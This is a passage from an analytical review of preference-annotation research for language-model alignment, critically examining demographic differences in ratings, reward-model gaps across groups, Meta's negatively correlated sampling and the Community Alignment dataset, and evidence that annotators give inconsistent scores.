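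Everyone first read the same definitions. The definition of toxicity, for example, covered rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups. Participants still gave different ratings to about 85% of the answers. The disagreement is less serious than that figure suggests, because about three people rated each answer and any difference counts, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". If half of all people would choose the same point on the five-point scale and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, three people would differ 87% of the time. The definitions also came without examples or practice, so the result is weak evidence about what proper training could achieve.

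Some answers also received both favourable and unfavourable ratings. When a prompt insulted women, the model called them a blessing and praised them as caring and nurturing, which a reader could find both kind and stereotyped. Among answers rated emotionally aware, 34% were also rated stereotypically biased and 21% toxic.

Ali and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. They report, for example, that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages are differences in odds. If 40% of women call an answer toxic, the odds are 40 to 60. Lowering those odds by 18% means that 35% of otherwise similar men would call it toxic. The last column of the table converts each difference in the same way.

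| Groups compared | Judgement | Difference in odds | If 40% of the second group agree, the first group's figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | 18% lower | 35% |
| Men and women | Stereotypically biased | 21% lower | 35% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | 27% higher | 46% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive and open | 28% higher | 46% |
| Black and White participants | Emotionally aware | 44% higher | 49% |
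| Black and White participants | Sensitive and open | 58% higher | 51% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | 41% lower | 28% |

Of the 70 such comparisons in the regression, these seven were statistically significant. All seven had p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result in 70 comparisons, so most of the differences are probably real. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five judgements.

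### Models trained on one group at a time

To compare two groups, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from each and used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each set. They treated the better-rated answer as chosen and the worse-rated one as rejected. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all without the usual safety restrictions, and pooled the results.

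Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The effects were specific. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

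Ali and colleagues attribute these gaps to fundamental differences in how the groups judge harm and emotional quality. The survey results alone can't establish this. Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but DPO learns from which answer in a pair was rated higher. If the only difference were that they rated every answer more generously, the order within each pair and the resulting training would have been the same. The gap must therefore come from differences in how the groups ordered the answers, from how noisy their ratings were, or from chance.

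Chance is hard to rule out because the datasets were small. The 138 Black participants rated five answers each, giving only 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Those ratings covered well under half of the 1,761 answers, so unless the researchers matched the two sets, White and Black participants mostly judged different answers. Using seven models doesn't solve this problem, because all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings and would have picked up the same quirks.

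The study reports no comparison between two models trained on ratings from separate random samples of White participants. If two such models also differed by four or five points, the gap between the models trained on White and Black participants' ratings would be weak evidence of a difference between ethnic groups.

### The standard behind the scores

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, not the participants, judged the trained models. Instructed to act as a fairness and safety researcher, it scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Two human experts rated 50 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average.

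A higher score therefore means that GPT-4o-mini rated a model's answers as more emotionally aware. Black participants might have preferred the answers of the model trained on their own ratings, even though GPT-4o-mini gave it a lower score. Ali and colleagues describe the gaps as "improvements" for the models trained on liberal, White and female feedback, but this assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is the right one.

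AI judges' ratings can match those of some social groups more closely than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' ratings of the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness of short texts with human annotators' ratings. When the models weren't told whose view to take, most gave ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Their ratings were also closest to those of college-educated annotators, but matched men's and women's about equally well. The study didn't test GPT-4o-mini, and none of its tasks measured emotional awareness. Still, the result is a reason to distrust the comparison between White and Black feedback more than the one between women's and men's.

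Asking the judge to take a group's perspective does not reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to judge offensiveness as a Black annotator would, the ratings moved further from those of actual Black annotators. Those annotators did find the texts more offensive than the average annotator did, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. A better test would be to have people from each group compare the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

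The emotional-awareness score may also measure something broader. Training on emotional-awareness ratings raised it by 8.3 points and training on toxicity ratings alone raised it by 6.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini may have given higher scores for general politeness, which either kind of training would increase.

### Majority votes, averages and every rating

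How the researchers processed the ratings affected the models' toxicity more than whose ratings they used. They trained models on all groups' toxicity ratings combined, processed in five ways, and measured how far toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column of the table is calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Treatment of the ratings | Labels left for training | Fall in toxicity |
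|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Pick one annotator's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But majority voting left a third as many labels to train on, and having fewer labels could by itself have weakened the training.

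Averaging also leaves one label per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that the number of labels is not the main explanation. With about three annotators and a five-point scale, there will often be no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why the majority rating did little better than one annotator's rating. An average uses all the ratings, so their random errors partly cancel.

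The table gives less support to the claim about minority views. Averaging works well even though it hides disagreement. If two people rate an answer's toxicity as 1 and a third rates it as 5, the majority label is 1 and the rounded average is 2. The third rating moves the average, but someone who saw only the 2 would not know that anybody had dissented. Picking one annotator at random, which keeps minority ratings in roughly their original proportion across the whole dataset, was less effective than the majority vote. These results favour using all the ratings to estimate an answer's toxicity, but they do not show that a model benefits from learning about dissent.

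The number of labels probably matters a great deal for unanimous answers. Only about 260 answers remained, and these were likely the most obvious cases. Keeping only unanimous answers is a more extreme version of NVIDIA's filtering, which removed disputed items to raise agreement.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate differences of opinion as an end in itself, because a dataset meant to record human values should record that people's values differ. They want developers to publish each annotator's labels so that others can decide how to combine them. This is reasonable even if training on averaged labels produces an equally good model. But publishing the labels doesn't show which ones reflect values and which are mistakes, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling them apart is difficult.

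The researchers also compared rating scales. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for yes or no, so the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the binary one. But the annotators never answered a yes-or-no question. The researchers converted the original ratings afterwards, and for the binary version they discarded everyone who had answered "neutral". About 60% of the loss in effectiveness came between three points and two, where the dataset also shrank. The experiment shows that discarding detail from existing ratings makes training less effective, but not how well annotators would have done with a binary question from the start.

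The choice of training algorithm had an even larger effect. When models were trained on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020. That difference is about four times the gap between the models trained on men's and women's ratings.

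### Disagreement within groups

If group membership explained most disagreement, people in the same group would largely agree. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is read like Cohen's kappa but works for any number of annotators, even when they have rated different items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For toxicity, α was 0.38 among both women and men. It was lowest among conservatives (0.33) and highest among Black participants (0.44), though probably no more than about 100 answers had two or more Black annotators. An α of 0.38 means that women disagreed with one another 62% as much as they would have if their ratings had been shuffled at random. Some of this disagreement will be differences of opinion and some will be inconsistency in each person's ratings, but the study could not separate the two because nobody rated an answer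 twice.

The small size of the group differences supports the same conclusion. Suppose again that 40% of women and 35% of men call an answer toxic. Two randomly chosen women then disagree 48% of the time, two men 46%, and a man and a woman 47%. Knowing that two annotators differ in gender therefore barely helps a developer predict whether they will agree. This is true even though every prompt concerned gender, where one might expect the difference to be largest.

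In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson described the ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating a group's average as a description of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group averages help to predict individuals, using 111,780 toxicity labels of online comments from 5,002 American annotators. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's own labels. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components but assigned annotators to groups at random.

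The model with real demographic groups did not predict labels significantly better than the basic model or the one with random groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score for women was 62.2 with the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. Comparing real groups with random ones shows whether a gain comes from the demographic information or from the added parameters. The US–German training experiment lacked this kind of control.

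Demographics may still be useful when a developer recruits new annotators and has no past labels from them. The basic model already had an average of about 22 labels from each person, so group membership could help only if it added information those labels lacked. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can be a useful starting point, and they expect groups to matter more when the texts are about those groups. They cite evidence that LGBTQ annotators, for example, find homophobic content more toxic than others do.

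*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reached a similar result with larger models. Fine-tuning them on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of the annotators' ratings, but training on each annotator's own ratings helped considerably. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites findings that moral values also predict safety labels better than demographics do. But collecting data on people's values is expensive, and the paper treats demographic groups as a useful substitute.

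How much an annotator's social group matters also depends on the task. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled social media posts about American elections. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the strongest link was 0.27, between political ideology and calling a post speculation. The link between political affiliation and the label "conspiracy" was 0.07. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), annotators chose the better of two ways to act in a situation, and their tendencies were similar across nationality, age and gender.

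### Reward models and users around the world

Small differences between groups could still leave a reward model serving some people worse than others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine public reward models with the preferences of more than 1,500 people worldwide in a dataset called PRISM. For each model, they calculated how often it agreed with the members of each group about which of two answers was better, then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

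Across the nine models, gaps ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, from 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity, and from 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. A developer who balanced annotators only by gender would have missed the largest gaps.

The religious gaps are probably inflated, however, because there were many more religious groups than genders. The gap between the highest and lowest figures tends to grow with the number of groups, especially if some are tiny. An agreement rate based on 100 comparisons has a standard error of nearly five points. One model's ten-point gap for religion was not statistically significant, though most of the others were.

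People in PRISM also judged answers to their own prompts. If one group's prompts produced pairs of very similar answers, a reward model would match that group's choices less often even if it had learned their preferences well. To tell whether lower agreement came from the prompts or from the model, researchers would need different groups to judge the same answers.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then trained the reward models to give those answers similar scores. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the average gap between groups fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 84.9% to 73.9%. A smaller gap does not by itself show that a model serves people better, since a model that chose at random would agree with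 every group half the time and have no gap. The imitated answers are another weakness, since AI judges imitated Black annotators badly in the work by Occhipinti and colleagues.

### What a balanced pool can balance

Balancing a pool of annotators corrects for average differences between the groups being balanced. If 35% of men and 40% of women call an answer toxic, the overall figure will be 36.5% in a pool that is 70% male and 37.5% in one that is half women. The correction is small here because the two groups give similar ratings. It would be larger for content that one group finds far more offensive than others do, and a developer who left that group out would miss an important objection.

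Fairness can also be a reason for balance. On Coyne's authority view, annotators may decide a contested question only if they represent the public, regardless of how much the groups differ. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. They recommend defining the target population, setting quotas for its groups and giving more weight to any that remain underrepresented.

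Quotas balance only the characteristics that researchers record. A pool with equal numbers of men and women may still contain too many people who are impatient or dislike being contradicted. Ali and colleagues accepted only Prolific workers whose approval rate from other researchers was above 95%. If these workers share a habit, it will be present in every demographic group, so comparing the groups will not reveal it. A random sample of the public would include unrecorded traits in roughly their natural proportions, but recruiting one is much harder than filling quotas on a crowdwork platform.

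Even a random sample of annotators keeps a bias that every group shares, such as the preference for longer answers in the egg example, because any mixture of the groups has the same bias. A balanced pool is also limited by the answers its annotators are shown. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, these are often too similar for people to express their differences.

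## Representative annotators in five countries and the answers they were shown

Even if annotators represent the public perfectly, their choices reveal little about what the public wants when all the answers they are shown have the same outlook. Researchers at Meta showed this with PRISM, an earlier attempt to collect preferences from a wider range of people. Li and colleagues found gaps between religious groups in the same dataset.

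### PRISM's participants

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and quotas elsewhere gave each world region a similar number of people. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

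Participants first described their background and values, then held six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something that reflected their values, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, and they acknowledge that the slider adds some noise. They didn't define a good answer because they wanted people's own opinions. They also told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, but longer answers still scored somewhat higher.

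Kirk and colleagues found in simulations that the American sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied with the winning model when only American men chose it than when a representative group did. No model would have been the first choice of more than 45% of Americans.

### A preference that no answer expresses

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. Suppose a developer recruits equal numbers of both groups, but all four of the model's replies are secular. The religious annotators have to choose one of them, perhaps the warmest or the shortest, and the data will show that everyone chose a secular answer.

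With the Bradley–Terry formula, training uses only the differences between the scores of answers that appeared together. If no religious answer appeared beside a secular one, we could add any fixed number of points to every religious answer's score without changing how well the model fits the data. The same problem arose in the driving game, where adding ten points for every move left all the choices unchanged. A real reward model would still score religious answers, but those scores would come from other prompts or from pre-training, not from these annotators.

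This bias doesn't depend on annotators making mistakes. Higher pay, training, a more balanced pool and more elaborate algorithms would all leave it in place. As Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, no training method can recover options that nobody was offered. The problem also weakens Coyne's authority view, because even a representative group can't settle a contested question if the developer's model has already removed one side's preferred answer.

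### What 15,000 people chose

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices with models' answers along two dimensions of values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and having a say in decisions.

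The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" or "Help me talk to my mom." About 70% of the prompts came with four answers that differed along one of the two dimensions. Two answers were at opposite ends, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's own open-weight model.

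The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Most people's averages were near the middle, but many were well to either side. The pattern was similar in all five countries, so on these everyday questions, recruiting in more countries would not by itself have added much variety on these dimensions.

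Each of the 21 models then answered the same prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closer to one end of the dimension than the balanced answer was. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers conclude that the models' answers match only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models did.

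That figure is less informative than it seems, because each person's score rests on very few choices. The main analysis excluded every case where someone picked the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American had fewer than three scored choices on each. If people had three on each and picked at random among the other answers, about 63% would score 0.5 or more on any given dimension, and 40% would do so on both. So if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, a figure close to 41% could arise even if nobody had a stable preference. The researchers could check this by testing whether people's scores on half of the prompts predict their scores on the other half.

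Leaving out the default answer also hides how popular it was. Random choice among the four options would give it 25%, but it received 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded it because it usually shared the outlook of one of the other answers, which gave that outlook two of the four options. This is a fair reason, but it is hard to argue that models fail most Americans when Americans chose a typical model answer most of the time. They may have liked its style more than its values. Even so, 39% of choices in the United States and 65% in India went to the other answers, which an ordinary preference dataset might never have offered.

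### How similar the models' answers are

The stronger evidence comes from sets of four answers, the most that annotators usually see. Developers normally generate each answer independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues report that 60–80% of such sets contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Their averages across models are even lower for traditional values, which appeared in only 15% of sets, compared with 30% for survival values. More randomness did not reliably widen the range of values, since a model can phrase the same outlook in many ways.

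The language mattered more. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

Researchers disagree about how alike models' answers are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give similar answers to open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this study's main comparison was too easy, because answers to the same prompt will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated prompts. Even answers expressing different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold 20–32% of the time. The pairs of answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor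 about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. But without a sample of human answers, nobody can say whether people would have been more original.

The Meta study partly avoids this objection because it measured the values in the answers, not how similar their wording was, and because it collected people's choices for comparison. It shows that people choose a wider range of answers than models normally offer. Its 15,000 participants did not write answers, so it does not show whether they would also write a wider range.

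### Asking for four different answers at once

Most models can write a traditional answer but seldom do unless asked. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this with a prompt alone, asking one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" so that it writes all four together.

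The average share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither. Generating answers independently would take many more answers to reach the same coverage. If 15% of sets of four contain a traditional answer, that implies about 4% of single answers are traditional. If that chance were the same for every prompt, an annotator would have to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

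GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" illustrate the difference. Its four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for answers reflecting diverse values, it welcomed the break in one, offered to talk through the task in another, suggested starting with five minutes of work in a third, and said in the fourth that life isn't all about productivity.

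Answers written this way could introduce a new confounder. If a model expresses its usual outlook fluently and others awkwardly, annotators may reject the others because of the writing. This might partly explain why the default Llama answer was so popular in the survey, since the other three came from a prompt that asked for contrasting perspectives.

### Training on PRISM's prompts

The researchers next tested whether models could learn these values from preference data. They paired about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of answers: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the answer closest to one assigned set of values, such as traditional values.

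They then adapted two Llama models in four ways. The simplest put ten prompts with their chosen answers into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, and DPO and GRPO each added a further stage of training. GPT-4o compared the adapted models with the originals on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the assigned value no more strongly than the original. The table averages the results over both models and all four values.

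| Method | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the instructions | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

The simulated annotator cared about only one value, while real annotators care about many things at once. Even so, it had little effect when the answers were alike, because the answers it chose between often expressed that value equally and the researchers broke such ties arbitrarily. Taking answers from 21 models helped only slightly, but asking one model for varied answers helped a great deal.

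Zhang and colleagues overstate the result in places. They write that existing data "cannot" teach these values, but GRPO on PRISM's original answers reached a 65% win rate for survival values in the smaller model. They also say that negatively correlated answers improved every method for every value, but with ten examples in the smaller model's instructions, the win rate for survival values was 43%, compared with 49% for PRISM's original answers. Several GRPO runs used a stronger penalty when training on the less varied answers, to stop the model from collapsing into refusals. That penalty also keeps a model close to its starting point, so it may account for part of the gap. However, DPO showed the same pattern with the same penalty for all three sets of answers.

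GPT-4o both chose the answers and scored the results, but this is less of a problem here than in the US–German experiment. The experiment tested whether training could pick up an annotator's preference, and GPT-4o's preference is enough to test that, even if it misjudges what counts as traditional. Its labels matched the researchers' 86% of the time on traditional values and 78% on survival values. But the experiment can't show how well the method works with human annotators, whose choices are noisier and depend on much more than values.

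### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta then used the method to collect preferences from people for a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one. In later turns, annotators wrote the prompts themselves, and all four answers were negatively correlated.

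The design addresses several problems in earlier projects. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, compared with one person per prompt in PRISM, so researchers can see directly where opinions differ. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, while the median in PRISM was 19, which makes individual habits easier to detect. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

Meta told the annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. The vendor paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Everyone completed ten practice tasks, some of which contained attention tests. In one test, the prompt requested a school essay and only one answer was that essay, while the others were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks.

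The annotators were less representative than the people in the YouGov survey. In India, 69% were men, and in the United States, 77% had a degree or had gone on to graduate study. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and Meta's vendor needed to check their explanations. Meta ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people whose mix of ages, genders and ethnicities came within ten percentage points of its targets. It gave up on balancing education. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

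The prepared questions, which Meta used Llama to write, also excluded some topics, including politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. Annotators could raise these topics in their own prompts, but those prompts usually lack the ten judgements that would show how much people disagree.

### Differences that someone must anticipate

Negatively correlated sampling can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two dimensions that social scientists had studied for decades, and they acknowledge that this is weaker evidence for other kinds of preference. A prompt for "diverse values" also leaves the choice of values to the model, so annotators won't see any outlook it omits. The prompt doesn't cover accuracy, length or flattery, so any variation in these is accidental.

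Before the main survey, the researchers looked for differences they had not expected. About 200 people in each country judged sample answers and could describe a better one if none suited them. For four more prompts, they wrote the answer they wanted from scratch. The researchers then sorted these answers by the values expressed in them and checked for values outside the four dimensions they had started with. This is a good way to find a missing option, because people can ask for something the model would never have offered. But the samples were small, each person saw only 14 prompts, and the researchers still had to recognise any new value in the answers.

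Releasing the data lets others look for influences that Meta did not consider. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, checked whether the American annotators favoured agreeable answers and found that they did on some subjects but favoured less agreeable answers on others. The annotators' written explanations may suggest further influences to test, though annotators can report only the ones they noticed.

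## Annotators who score the same answer differently

Recruiting a wider range of people helps only if those people have opinions about the answers they rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that annotators often have no such opinions. They want developers to check whether recorded responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. To support this, they searched two public datasets for people who had given very different scores to the same or similar material.

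### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change a survey's results.

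The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995, which is that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas into four kinds of response, each of which calls for a different remedy:

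| Kind of response | What happens | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but has to give a score | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms an opinion on the spot, and it depends on what they happen to notice | Improve the question and interpret the response cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
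| Genuine preference | The annotator has a view and would express it again | Use the response for training |

The boundaries are gradual. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator picks answer A 75% of the time, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference.

The developer can't tell from a single score which kind of response it is, so they have to ask again. Scores that change when the same request is repeated suggest a non-attitude, while scores that change when the request is reworded suggest a constructed preference. Neither test detects an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" in an unintended way.

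### Repeated answers in PRISM

Some PRISM participants rated similar material more than once, although PRISM was not designed as a repeat test. To find them, the researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs of prompts from the same annotator with a similarity of at least 0.9. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale, which is roughly one standard deviation of the score changes within an annotator. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

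The prompts were identical in 135 of those 136 pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65, and in 44 the same model had also written both. Someone who asks two models the same question and prefers one reply is not being inconsistent.

The same problem probably affects a more striking claim, that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues report a similar figure, 54.9%, for a much larger set of 43,933 pairs. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations starts with up to four answers to the same prompt, which form up to six pairs, so the openings alone could supply up to 48,066 pairs. The larger set therefore seems to consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to score differently.

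The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In the most extreme case, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.

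Some of these differences may come from the rating screen. After the opening turn, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two answers from the same model side by side, which could be identical. They also found unusually many scores at exactly 50, where the slider started. One participant gave identical replies 100 and 50. The replies mentioned investment tips from earlier in the conversation, so both probably appeared on one screen, and the participant may have scored one and left the other slider at 50. This can't fully explain the greeting, because three copies from one model could not all have appeared on one screen, and someone had to move the slider to give scores of 10 and 100.

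The repeats also provide little evidence about the value judgements that most concern Ghafouri and colleagues, because only four of the 44 involved contested values, while 26 were greetings, thanks or factual questions. The researchers examined only repeats with different scores, so they can't estimate how often people scored the same answer consistently. They also classified the repeats themselves, and they acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. They counted all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this largely follows from their method, which was to ask whether they could imagine a plausible preference about the content.

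### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 Americans to rate 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave them seven pairs of requests and 673 pairs of ratings, of which 240 (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points.

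Many of these differences were reasonable. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful. For example, one asked how a school records its students' grades, while the other asked what personal details it keeps about them. About 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction the researchers expected. A stricter classification leaves 78 strongly inconsistent cases, or 11.6% of the total.

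The researchers judged the other three pairs equivalent:

| Subject of both requests | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

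One annotator gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. The first asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but "maximise power output" sounds more like an engineering goal, so annotators may have thought the requests differed in intent.

The averages help to separate noise from bias. For the app requests, many individuals gave very different ratings, but the averages were only about one point apart, which suggests noise. For the reactor requests, the averages were 15 points apart, which suggests that the wording biased the ratings. A rewording test can therefore show that something in the wording affects people's judgement before anyone knows what it is. But the developer still has to choose which wordings to compare and be sure that they ask for the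 same thing.

Three pairs are too few to show how common such effects are. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings.

### Consistency and strictness

The researchers next asked whether inconsistent annotators give different ratings on average. Since PluriHarms contains no repeats, they measured how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

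inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of their ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

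But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Asking how background checks for guns work is much less harmful than asking how to sell guns illegally. An annotator who rates both requests 90 may get a lower ratio than one who rates them 5 and 95, even though the second has judged them more carefully.

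The top of the scale could also make strict annotators look consistent if the limit mainly affects the most serious themes. For example, two annotators might agree completely on how requests compare, but the strict one adds 40 points to every rating, up to the maximum of 100. Rating everything near 100 would not be enough, because that would shrink both variances in the ratio.

| | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator |
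|---|---|---|
| Ratings on a mild theme | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Ratings on a serious theme | 50, 65, 80, 95 | 90, 100, 100, 100 |
| Average rating | 44 | 76 |
| Ratio for the mild theme | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Ratio for the serious theme | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Average ratio | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The strict annotator appears more consistent only because the scale stops at 100. This could have happened in PluriHarms, where ratings of the clearly harmful test requests averaged 92.0. It is unclear how much of the 13-point gap this limit explains. Asking people to rate the same requests twice would be a better test of consistency.

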